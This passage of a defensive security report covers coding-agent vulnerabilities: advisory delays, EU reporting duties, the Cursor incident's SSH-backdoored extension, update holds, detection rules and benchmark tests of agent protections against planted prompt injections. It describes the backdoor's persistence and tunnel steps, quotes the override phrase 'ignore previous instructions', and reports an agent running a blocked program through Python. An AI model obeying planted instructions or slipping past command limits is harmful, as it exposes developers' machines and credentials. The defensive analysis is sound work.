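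Segal and colleagues mainly examined whether GitHub handled an advisory differently when a coding agent had helped write the fix. They found 469 advisories whose linked commits credited an agent or added files for one. For the 468 they could time, the mean delay was 21.95 days, compared with 19.45 for other advisories from the same months. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Agents might still add to the queue by helping people find and fix more flaws, but the study did not test this.

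GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) gives the company's own account of the same backlog. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. The number of advisories published by projects had increased from about 650 a week in January to more than 5,000. GitHub had been missing its internal targets since mid-April, and a meaningful share of advisories were taking several weeks.

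GitHub has improved its automation and given reviewers AI tools for research, but people still make every decision. GitHub argues that publishing without human review would produce many false alarms. This concern is fair, because a scanner that flags the wrong package wastes the time of every team that uses it. GitHub also says that it prioritizes critical flaws, but Segal and colleagues found that reviews mostly followed the order of publication, so a defender shouldn't assume that a serious flaw will be reviewed sooner.

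Because of the backlog, new advisories now take longer to trigger alerts from Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning projects about vulnerable packages. Unreviewed advisories are visible in the database in the meantime, but GitHub hasn't confirmed which packages and versions they affect.

Anthropic released the fix for CVE-2026-55607 on 4 June, the CVE record appeared on 29 June, and GitLab's database entry, *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), is dated 24 July. A team that pinned its version and relied on GitLab's database would have waited 50 days after the fix for a warning. For the last 25 of those days, attackers could read about the flaw too. Subscribing to Anthropic's advisories would have avoided those 25 days of delay.

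### Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws to the authorities. The Act covers most software that a company supplies commercially in the EU, which should include the main coding agents. The duty also applies to products that were already on the market.

It begins when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Article 14 of the Act sets three deadlines:

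- **Within 24 hours**, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- **Within 72 hours**, it sends a fuller notification with general information about the product, the exploit and any measures that users can take.
- **Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available**, it sends a final report on the flaw, its severity and the remedy.

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. The same two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker tamper with the product's updates. The final report on such an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

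The reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). If a company has its main establishment in the EU, its reports go to the CSIRT of the country where that establishment is located. The CSIRT normally shares each report with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but can delay this for security reasons.

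None of these reports has to be public. They may describe a flaw that attackers are using and the manufacturer can't yet fix, so publishing them could help more attackers. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and what they can do. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, and an email to customers can be enough. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the CSIRT can. It can also inform the public, or require the manufacturer to, if that is necessary to limit a severe incident.

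Even if the duty had applied at the time, vendors would probably not have had to report most of the flaws in the table, because researchers found them and no one was known to have exploited them. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), for example, lists exploitation of that flaw as "none". The 24-hour deadline therefore doesn't shorten the disclosure lag for an ordinary research finding. It could help a defender when attackers are already using a flaw, but only if the vendor's message reaches the right person. Companies should give each vendor a security contact address that several people read.

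From 11 December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a security update for it. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had the chance to install the update. A ten-day delay would easily fit that exception, but a vendor that waited 146 days would have to explain why users still needed more time.

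## Updating agents without installing a malicious release

A coding agent that updates itself usually gets a fix before the advisory appears, but it installs a malicious release just as quickly. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Editors with automatic updates on could have installed it.

Companies have four basic ways to handle updates:

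| Policy | When a fix arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Within hours, or at the next start | A malicious release arrives just as fast |
| A short hold, such as one day | When the hold ends | Every flaw stays open a little longer |
| A pinned version with scheduled upgrades | On the next upgrade date | Flaws stay open for weeks, or longer if someone forgets the schedule |
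| A minimum version that the administrator enforces | When the administrator raises the minimum | Nothing stops a machine from installing a newer, malicious release |

Most companies will want to combine a hold with a minimum version. The hold keeps machines from installing a release that nobody has examined yet, and the minimum forces machines that have fallen behind to update.

Pinning alone doesn't keep out a malicious release. A team that upgrades on the first of each month and takes the newest version may install one that is two hours old. The scheduled upgrade should therefore use a version that has been out for at least a day.

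### How the tampered copy got into Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, traces the attack to Fireworks AI, an outside company that Cursor used for training and running models:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. According to Cursor, Fireworks had exposed it.
2. The key gave access to stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
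3. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, where there were more credentials to steal.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place tampered copies of the extension in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads.

The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on their data. A password that an agent reads during a session can therefore reach a vendor's storage and, from there, the vendor's suppliers.

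Cursor's monitoring had already detected the break-in. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor had revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but the attacker still had a credential that could be used to publish extensions. TecnoAndroid adds that the security company Wiz considers the incident part of a series of attacks on AI developer platforms, which Wiz calls Black October.

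The marketplace served the tampered copies from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. Its first notice listed only version 2.1.313, and Cursor added 2.1.312 the next day, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). A team that had searched its machines for 2.1.313 on the first day therefore had to search again for 2.1.312.

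### Open VSX did not serve it

Early reports blamed Open VSX, an open marketplace that supplies extensions to editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes its sample as coming from there but also states that the sample's provenance "is not established".

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* likewise reported that Phorion, a Mac security company, had found the malicious version on Open VSX. It later added that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this. On 30 October, Phorion corrected its own post to name Cursor's marketplace instead.

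Cursor has since stated that Open VSX never had the malware. The statement is credible because it leaves Cursor's own systems as the only source. It also explains the confusion about where the malware came from, since Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX and the attacker replaced the copies in Cursor's cache.

Other official channels appear to have been clean too. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft found no sign of the malicious package in its own extension marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic confirmed to Microsoft that Anthropic's systems were not breached. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses the malicious code.

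### What the extension installed

The attacker changed only one file, `extension.js`, adding 66 lines ahead of Anthropic's code. They ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened Claude Code. Claude Code's approval prompts and sandbox offered no protection because the extension ran with the editor's permissions.

The added code did the following:

- It sent the attacker the computer's name, the user's name, the public IP address and the email address in the Git settings. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values.
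- It added the attacker's SSH key to `authorized_keys`, under the harmless-looking label `svc-telemetry`.
- It tried to turn on the computer's SSH service, which accepts remote logins.
- It tried to open a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which the attacker could connect back to the computer. This can get past a firewall that blocks incoming connections.
- It tried to restart the tunnel after every reboot, using a start-up file on Macs and a scheduled task or the Startup folder on Windows.

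Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, pointed out that even without the variables' values, the attacker could tell from their names which machines held cloud credentials and were worth attacking first.

The attacker probably couldn't log in on most machines, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Phorion also found a bug in the Mac version. Without administrator rights, the code's check for whether remote login was off returned an error, and the code then skipped the step that would have turned it on. Hall warned that the backdoor would still work on a Mac where remote login was already on, or where the user turned it on later.

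Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, which disabled the tunnel. But the SSH key stays on the machine until someone removes it. If the machine accepts SSH connections from the network, the attacker may be able to log in without the tunnel.

### Why uninstalling was not enough

The start-up entries ran scripts that the malware had saved outside the extension's folder. Uninstalling the extension left those scripts and the SSH key in place, and so did updating to version 2.1.314, the clean release that Anthropic had published to Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace by 30 October, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

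Cursor's *Security notice* provides a command that searches `authorized_keys` for `svc-telemetry`, along with clean-up scripts for Mac and Windows. For an affected machine, it advises the following:

1. Isolate the machine from the network.
2. Remove the SSH key, the start-up entries and any running tunnel, and consider rebuilding the machine.
3. From a different, trusted machine, replace every credential that the affected one could reach and end its open sessions.

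Cursor's command reports a machine without the key as unaffected, but that result may be wrong. According to OpenSourceMalware, the malicious code kept running after nearly all errors. It could therefore have failed to save the key and still sent the machine's details, so teams should also check their installation records for the two versions. Cursor lists only Mac and Windows builds as affected, but the code also contained instructions for Linux, so Linux users who installed the extension from Cursor that day should check too.

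Phorion suggests checking whether the attacker logged in by searching the SSH logs for logins from `localhost` that used the `svc-telemetry` key, because a login through the tunnel appears to come from the machine itself.

### When a hold pays

A hold gives researchers time to find a malicious release, but it also delays every genuine fix. A simple calculation compares the two effects for one company. It uses four quantities:

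- λ is the number of security fixes the vendor releases in a year.
- h is the length of the hold in days.
- q is the chance, on any one day, that an attacker exploits a given unfixed flaw at the company.
- μ is the number of malicious releases a year that the company would have installed without a hold, and that someone catches before the hold ends.

The hold delays each fix by h days. If each day of delay adds a risk q of an incident, each delayed fix adds a risk of about h × q. With λ fixes a year, the hold causes about λhq incidents a year and prevents μ. If both kinds of incident do equal damage, the hold reduces total damage when μ > λhq.

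Suppose λ is 30, q is 0.0001 and μ is 0.2, or one malicious release every five years. Nobody has measured q or μ, so those values are illustrative. A λ of 30 is plausible for Claude Code, which had 15 CVEs in the first nine months of 2026 as well as fixes that got no CVE.

| Hold | Incidents a year caused by late fixes | Value of q at which the hold stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.003 | 0.0067 |
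| 7 days | 0.021 | 0.00095 |
| 30 days | 0.09 | 0.00022 |

All three holds are worthwhile because each causes fewer than 0.2 incidents a year, but this conclusion is much more robust for the one-day hold. A one-day hold would stop being worthwhile only if the daily risk were 67 times the assumed level, whereas a 30-day hold would become a bad choice at a little over twice the assumed level.

The one-day hold is still worthwhile if malicious releases are much rarer. With the same λ and q, it breaks even at 0.003 malicious releases a year, or about one every 330 years.

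A one-day hold and a 30-day hold would both have avoided a release that someone caught within 11 hours. The extra 29 days would have caused another 0.087 incidents a year and prevented none. They would be worthwhile only if the company would otherwise install, more than once every 11 or 12 years, a malicious release that takes between one and 30 days to catch.

The disclosure lag is another reason to keep the hold short. A one-day hold would have ended before any of the 14 Claude Code advisories with known dates was published, while a 30-day hold would still have been in effect when seven of them came out.

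The two kinds of incident may not do equal damage. If a malicious release did only a tenth of the damage of an exploited flaw, perhaps because its backdoor usually failed, the benefit would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. A one-day hold would still prevent more damage than it caused, but a seven-day hold would cause slightly more than it prevented. A release that stole credentials from every developer at once would justify a longer hold.

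Holds can help even if everyone waits, despite the common objection that someone has to install a release before its malware is noticed. Researchers can find malicious code by reading a package, without waiting for it to harm anyone, which is how OpenSourceMalware identified the attacker's 66 lines. Malware that is better hidden might take much longer to find.

The hold should have an exception for urgent fixes. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a fast route for urgent, verified patches alongside pinning, staged deployment or a short review window. This route should cover fixes for flaws that attackers are already using or that let a stranger's content run commands without approval. An administrator should confirm the release on the vendor's own site before skipping the hold, because an attacker could label a malicious release as urgent.

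### Which updates an administrator has to control

Turning off one automatic update may leave others running, because the agent, its editor extension and its plugins can all update separately:

| Product | Updates to account for |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The program and its editor extensions update when it starts, and plugins update in the background |
| Codex | Plugins update in the background, and the command-line and desktop builds have separate versions |
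| GitHub Copilot | Administrators can choose the plugin marketplaces for the command-line version, but this doesn't set the version of Copilot itself |
| Cursor | The editor updates extensions automatically, including those from other vendors, unless the user changes the setting |

The entry on Claude Code's program and extensions comes from the 2025 Claude Code advisory in GitLab's database. Given that entry, controlling only the editor's updates may not hold back the Claude Code extension. In the October incident, however, a company that controlled only Claude Code's updates would still have been exposed through Cursor. Background plugin updates should also be held back, since they made Plugin4Shell a zero-click attack.

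An administrator should test each control before relying on it. The simplest test is to install an older version on a spare machine, apply the setting, restart the agent and the editor, and see whether anything updates. Even a setting that passes this test doesn't enforce a policy if users can change it back.

Where a product has no suitable control, the company's device-management software can often install an approved version on every machine and replace any copy older than the minimum version. For an agent that runs in a container, the administrator can build an image with the approved version and have developers start the agent only from that image.

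A hold should apply to a particular file as well as to a version number. The attacker in the Cursor case replaced files in a cache, so even a version number that had been available for a week could have led to a malicious download. A company can download each new release once, keep that copy and record its hash. If nobody has reported a problem by the end of the hold, every machine installs the stored copy, so later changes in the marketplace don't affect the company's machines.

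### Checking the version that is actually running

On Mac or Linux, `which -a claude` lists every copy of Claude Code that the terminal can find, and `Get-Command claude -All` does the same in Windows PowerShell. Running each copy by its full path with `--version` shows which are out of date. The same method works for Codex and other command-line agents. It won't find copies inside editor extensions, containers or desktop programs, so those need separate checks.

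**Editor extensions.** `code --list-extensions --show-versions` lists the extensions installed in VS Code and their versions, and replacing `code` with `cursor` should do the same for Cursor. An editor connected to a remote server or container may keep some extensions there, so the check has to run in that environment too. The command shows only what is installed, and an editor that was open during an update may still be running the old version, so it needs a restart.

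Updating the agent on a developer's computer doesn't update copies inside containers. The administrator should run the agent's version command in each image, rebuild outdated images, and then replace containers running from the old ones. An image tag such as `latest` can refer to different images over time, so the inventory should record each image's digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents.

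In a build pipeline, the most reliable method is to have the job print the agent's version just before starting it, so that the job can then stop if the version is below the company's minimum. This also catches forgotten pinned versions, and the log records the version in case someone later needs to work out which runs were vulnerable.

None of these checks proves that a copy is genuine. The tampered extension was labeled as an ordinary Claude Code release and appeared under Anthropic's name. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Sharma told Help Net Security. Checking only the Claude program bundled inside the extension would also have missed the tampering, because that program was Anthropic's official one.

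Comparing hashes is more useful. Cursor published the hashes of two tampered packages, one for Macs with Apple processors and one for Windows. A package that matches either hash is malicious, but one that matches neither may still be malicious, because the attacker tampered with more than one version. A stronger check is to get the same version for the same platform from a second official source, such as Microsoft's marketplace, and compare all the files. This comparison would have shown a difference in `extension.js`.

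## Writing, testing and updating detection rules

A detection rule can give some protection against a flaw that has no fix yet. It can also show whether anyone exploited a flaw before the company installed the fix. But a badly chosen rule floods a security team with false alarms, so choosing what to match needs as much thought as the flaw.

### What a rule can inspect

| What the rule inspects | Example of a match | What it misses |
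|---|---|---|
| Text entering the model | A README that tells the agent to disregard its instructions | The same request in other words |
| Tool-call arguments | An install command that adds an unknown package server | What a harmless-looking command does once it runs |
| Plugin files | A skill whose example code uploads private files | Code that the plugin downloads later |
| Processes | A text tool that starts a shell | Anything the agent does without starting another program |
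| File writes | A new line in `authorized_keys` | Theft that only reads files |
| Network connections | A connection to an unfamiliar server | Data that leaves through a permitted site such as GitHub |

Rules that check text, tool calls and plugin files can stop an attack before anything runs. Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, for example, searches skills for known patterns, traces how their Python code handles data, and can use a language model to judge the text. Cisco warns that a scan with no findings doesn't prove a skill is safe.

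Rules that match processes, file writes and connections usually raise an alarm only after the event, but they work however the attacker phrased the instructions. A rule can also combine several events. For example, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, a rule from the security monitoring vendor Elastic, matches an agent that encodes or compresses data and then connects to the network.

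### Matching the wording or the effect

One rule in Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open collection of detection rules for AI agents, searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Such a rule is quick to write and can block the text before the model reads it, but an attacker can get past it by rephrasing.

Lists of forbidden code fail in the same way as the lists of forbidden commands described earlier. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building AI agents. The framework inserted a search term chosen by the model into a line of Python, then ran that line. A check blocked code that contained certain names, but Microsoft's researchers used other names to start a program on the host.

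Microsoft also published hunting queries that search a company's records for cases where a Semantic Kernel process started a command shell, a download tool or a similar program, regardless of what text caused this.

Those queries won't work for coding agents without changes, because a coding agent starts a shell many times a day. The rule has to detect an effect that programming work seldom produces, such as a change to the keys that control remote logins.

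### From an advisory to a finished rule

CVE-2026-25725 is a good starting point for a detection rule. It let sandboxed code create a missing Claude Code settings file with a hook in it. A rule based on it would match when a program started by the agent changes the agent's own settings. The same rule can cover `authorized_keys`, which both GhostApproval and October's tampered extension targeted.

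A first attempt might raise an alarm when a child process of Claude Code modifies `.claude/settings.json`. It has four faults:

- The agent usually runs commands through a shell, so the process that writes the file may be a grandchild. The rule has to check every ancestor.
- The exploit creates the file, so a rule limited to modifications misses it.
- With a symlink, the requested path differs from the file that changes.
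- An agent's editing tool may write the file without starting a child process, so the rule has to cover the agent as well.

The corrected rule looks like this in pseudocode:

```
AGENTS   = Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI, Cursor
KEYS     = ~/.ssh/authorized_keys
SETTINGS = the agents' settings and MCP files,
           in the home folder and in every project

when a process creates, changes, renames or replaces a file:
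    file   = its real location, after following links
    writer = the process that made the change

    if neither writer nor any ancestor is in AGENTS:
        ignore the event
    if file is in KEYS:
        raise a high-severity alarm
    if file is in SETTINGS:
        if the change affects a hook, MCP server, permission,
           environment variable or sandbox option:
            raise a medium-severity alarm
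        otherwise:
            record the event without an alarm
```

The earlier list of sensitive paths can supply `SETTINGS`. The names in `AGENTS` need care because an agent that runs on Node.js may appear in the records as `node`. Microsoft's queries handle a similar problem by searching the command line of `dotnet.exe` for signs of Semantic Kernel.

Working through eight samples by hand gives these results:

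| Sample | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sandboxed script creates `.claude/settings.json` with a hook | Hostile | Alarm |
| The agent edits a project file that is really a link to `authorized_keys` | Hostile | Alarm |
| The agent installs a package whose install script adds an SSH key | Hostile | Alarm |
| A command schedules a task that adds a key an hour later | Hostile | Missed |
| A developer adds a key from an ordinary terminal | Benign | No alarm |
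| The agent changes its colour theme at the user's request | Benign | Recorded only |
| The agent switches to a colleague's branch, which has a new hook | Benign | False alarm |
| A developer adds a key in Cursor's built-in terminal | Benign | False alarm |

The rule misses the scheduled task because the operating system's scheduler starts it, so the agent is no longer an ancestor. The simplest fix is to raise an alarm for every change to `authorized_keys`, whoever makes it. The file rarely changes on most laptops, so a few extra alarms are acceptable. For the branch, the rule could skip the alarm when the settings file matches a version that the company has reviewed, and it should still raise one for a stranger's new hook.

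Eight samples are too few to estimate an error rate. Before relying on the rule, a defender should rerun the hostile samples in a disposable virtual machine, with a throwaway key and a hook that only opens the calculator. A week of file records from ordinary developers' machines would supply the benign samples. The defender should repeat the tests after each major update to an agent, in case its process or folder names have changed.

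This rule would probably have caught October's tampered extension, which ran inside Cursor, even if the rule's author had known nothing about that attack.

### How Elastic's rules compare

Two of Elastic's ready-made rules target similar activity. *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) matches processes with names such as `claude`, `codex` and `cursor` when they open or change password stores or the shell's start-up files. It would miss all the SSH samples above, because its file list includes `known_hosts` but not `authorized_keys`. It also checks only the process's own name, not its ancestors' names. The rule's description mentions SSH private keys, but the query doesn't list their file names.

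Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* covers the settings of Claude, Cursor, Codex and other tools. It would not have detected an exploit of CVE-2026-25725, a flaw in the Linux sandbox, because the rule runs only on macOS and Windows and matches changes to existing files but not the creation of new ones. It alerts only if a process hasn't changed such files within a set period. This reduces noise, but an agent that often edits its own settings may stop triggering alerts.

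Elastic's rules have benefited from many corrections. The settings rule was at version 4 in Elastic's *Update v8.19.18* and has since reached version 10, with a long list of exceptions for logs, caches, lock files and temporary folders. Each exception also creates a blind spot. For example, the rule ignores `.claude/plugins`, so it would not raise an alert if an attacker changed a plugin there.

A defender can use Elastic's rules as a base and add the missing files, events and ancestors. Another Elastic rule already gives critical priority to any alert that comes from an agent or one of its descendants, but a different rule has to raise the alert first.

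### Agent Threat Rules: format, adopters and evidence

Adam Lin launched ATR in 2026 and maintains it alone. Each rule is a text file in YAML, a format for structured data. It contains an identifier such as ATR-2026-00001, a severity, the kind of content to scan, one or more patterns, and sample texts that should and shouldn't match. An experimental rule needs at least one sample of each kind, and a stable rule needs at least five, according to the project's README, which Socket's *agent-threat-rules* reproduces. The same page lists the number of rules as 421, 444 and 450 in different places.

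ATR supplies an engine, the program that applies the rules, in TypeScript and in a version for Python. It can also convert rules into searches for the monitoring products Splunk and Elasticsearch. The Python version matches only text patterns and can't link several events, according to Agent Threat Rules. It therefore suits prompts, tool calls and skills, but not the rule above, which depends on a process's ancestors. InnerWarden's *ATR* is a separate repository with 71 rules and an engine in Rust.

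The project lists four adopters: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Cisco's skill scanner, the threat-sharing platform MISP, and Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast. It links to the code changes each has accepted. But Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* notes that adopters add themselves to the list without prior approval.

Outside evidence is thinner:

- MISP had 336 ATR rules in its own catalogue in June 2026.
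- FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, part of a finance-industry framework for governing AI, cites three rules.
- devops-actions' *ATR Scan* (2026) counted no repositories that used ATR's GitHub Action in April.

The first two confirm that other organisations know the project, but neither tested how well its rules detect attacks.

Adamthereal writes in *ATR Implements the Detection Layer the NSA Identified as Missing in MCP* that new rules follow a CVE within hours, and that ATR published rules for the two Semantic Kernel flaws 2 hours and 16 minutes after Microsoft disclosed them. The project's README counts the time from a much later event, when Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed test cases for the toolkit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) give the CVE dates.

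| Date in 2026 | Event | Time until ATR's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | CVE-2026-25592 becomes public | 94 days |
| 19 February | CVE-2026-26030 becomes public | 81 days |
| 7 May | Microsoft publishes its detailed post | 4 days |
| 11 May, 06:07 UTC | Copilot proposes the test cases | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 11 May, 08:24 UTC | ATR releases both rules | – |

Even then, the new rules matched only two of the four test cases. Two hours from test case to release is fast, but a team relying only on ATR would have had no rule for about three months.

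The rule for Claude Code's trust-prompt flaw, CVE-2025-59536, probably took longer. The flaw became public in October 2025. Its rule is number 00523, while the Semantic Kernel rules from May are 00440 and 00441. If the project numbers its rules in order, the Claude Code rule arrived more than seven months after the CVE.

**How much the rules detect.** ATR publishes results for many test sets, including poor ones:

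| Test set | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 650 | 98.0% |
| All attack types in NVIDIA's testing tool, garak | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

PromptBench and PromptInject consist of paraphrased attacks, which the project says its patterns can't match. Lin told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. Passing those tests therefore shows that a rule's pattern works as written, but not that it will catch new attacks.

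ATR's false-positive rates also need careful reading, because it lists 0.0% for nearly every test set, including sets that contain only attacks, where a false alarm is impossible. Its scan of 96,096 published skills is more informative. ATR flagged 1.35% of them, or about 1,300, and the project confirmed 751 as malicious, so up to 42% of the flagged skills could have been harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

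Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, and one is hostile. A rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about 100 of the 99,999 harmless calls. Even if it also catches the hostile one, only about one alarm in 101 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than eight hours.

In general, if p is the share of calls that are hostile, r the share of hostile calls the rule catches, and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

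pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With p at 1 in 100,000 and r at 1, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

Narrowing a rule is usually easier than making it a hundred times more accurate. The rule for SSH keys and agent settings, for example, applies to very few tool calls. If agents made 40 harmless changes to those files a day and the rule flagged 5% of them, it would raise two false alarms a day.

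Alerting only when two suspicious events occur together also reduces false alarms. If each occurs in 0.1% of harmless calls and they are independent, both occur in one call per million, or one false alarm every ten days at 100,000 calls a day. In practice, such events often occur together. A normal build may start unfamiliar programs and contact unfamiliar servers within the same minute, so a defender should measure the combined rate on real records.

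False positives matter even more for a rule that blocks actions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule would interrupt developers' legitimate work about 100 times a day, and they would soon look for a way to turn it off.

### What built-in protections stop, and what they cost

Blocking a whole class of actions avoids the alarms, but it can also stop the agent from doing its job. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme.

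The study used 23 programming tasks, with hostile material planted in the files, tools and services that the agent would use. Each task had separate automatic checks for whether the agent had done the work and whether the attack had taken effect. Protections were switched on or off one at a time, and each combination was run ten times, for 2,500 runs in all. Every agent used the same model, GLM-5.2.

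| Protection | Attack checks that succeeded, off to on | Task checks passed, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% to 1.3% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% to 54.2% | 73.3% to 73.9% |
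| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% to 40.3% | 100% to 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% to 23.3% | 85.0% to 83.1% |

The injection filter, which matches explicit phrases in tool output, stopped almost no attacks. The planted instructions looked like ordinary steps in the work, so they contained few phrases for the filter to match. This is consistent with ATR's failures on paraphrased attacks.

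Network isolation was the most effective protection overall, but it stopped agents from installing packages and using other services that the tasks required, which accounted for 161 of the 162 task checks lost. A sandbox that permits only an approved package server might keep most of the protection while losing fewer task checks, provided the attack has to send data to a different server.

Results differ widely between products, which averages don't show. Limits on file paths cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, but it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. The drop in completed tasks in untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in them. The other four agents compared still passed every task check.

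The list of forbidden commands did surprisingly well, given how many gaps Chen and Lin found in such lists, but nobody rewrote the attacks to get around a particular list. A list can fail when there is another way to run the same program. In one run with a list of permitted commands, Qwen Code blocked a hostile checking program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues also tested auto-approve, which skips approval checks. Turning it on raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6% and the share of task checks completed from 77.1% to 95.4%. With it off, a second model answered the approval requests, so the result is weak evidence of how human users would decide. The rates would also differ with another model. Still, based on the comparison, it makes sense for defenders to try limits on commands, paths and MCP tools first, because they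 take little work, and to test each one in the company's own product.

Many of these protections are off until someone turns them on. In a wider survey of 40 agents, Zhu, Huang and colleagues confirmed 175 protections, not counting auto-approve, and 83 of them were off by default.

### Releasing, withdrawing and retiring rules

Before ATR existed, *Rapid Response* (2024) tested the idea of updating a filter soon after a new jailbreak appears. It used a model to generate many similar jailbreaks from a few examples of the new one, then trained the filter on them. Afterwards, jailbreaks, including ones unlike the examples, succeeded much less often, and the filter refused only slightly more harmless requests.

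A fixed set of jailbreaks is easier to block than an attacker who studies the filter and tries again, as the repeated fixes and bypasses in Claude Code's GitHub Action showed. The method is still useful for testing. When a disclosure contains only one example, a defender can have a model write variants and check how many the new rule catches.

A new rule can go into use in stages:

1. **Run it on old records.** This gives a first count of false alarms and may reveal a past attack.
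2. **Turn it on without blocking.** A week or two on developers' machines shows which legitimate work triggers it.
3. **Let it block for a small group, then for everyone.** Rules that often match normal work should stay at the alarm stage.

Some products support this. For example, a skill scanner from Palo Alto Networks (2026) lets an administrator choose for each rule whether a match blocks the skill or only records an alert. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a company may reasonably skip the second stage and accept some interruptions.

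Microsoft advises searching old records from the day a vulnerable version was installed to the day of the fix, but its sample queries cover only the last 30 days. Anyone who ran them unchanged on 7 May would have searched back only to 7 April, although CVE-2026-26030 had been public since 19 February. A machine fixed in March would have looked clean even if it had been attacked before the fix.

Companies need a quick way to withdraw a bad rule, because one careless pattern can block every agent at once. The previous version should stay available, and the person on call should be able to switch a single rule from blocking to raising alarms. Pinning the rules to a chosen version also helps. According to Agent Threat Rules, users who get its rules through Git or npm can do this, but its GitHub Action applies the latest rules automatically. A company that uses the Action to block builds would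 get a faulty rule as soon as the project released it.

Every rule should have an owner, a link to the disclosure behind it and a review date. Teams can remove a rule that matches the wording of one exploit once no laptop, container or pipeline runs an affected version, but they should usually keep a rule that matches an exploit's effect, because the next flaw may have the same effect. ATR marks old rules as deprecated, and its engines ignore them by default.

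Exceptions also need an end date, or they accumulate until the rule matches very little. In Palo Alto Networks' scanner, an administrator who dismisses a false alarm trusts one version of the skill, so the exception doesn't automatically cover later versions.

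## What a response time of one day changes compared with months

In a 2026 ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took over three months to install critical patches on their critical systems. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) contrasts this delay with the speed of attackers, who can turn a new disclosure into a working attack within days, and sometimes hours or minutes. The risk to a slow company depends on how often attackers move that fast.

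### How soon attackers act

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared the dates of CVE records with the dates on which CISA added the flaws to its KEV catalogue. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median interval was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record. Neither the median nor the percentage shows a trend.

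Vendors don't seem to have become faster or slower at fixing flaws. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors, and publishes the dates of each report and fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases.

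The 90-day cut-off leaves out flaws that attackers take up later. VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws and counts those too. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 495 flaws had their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year:

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
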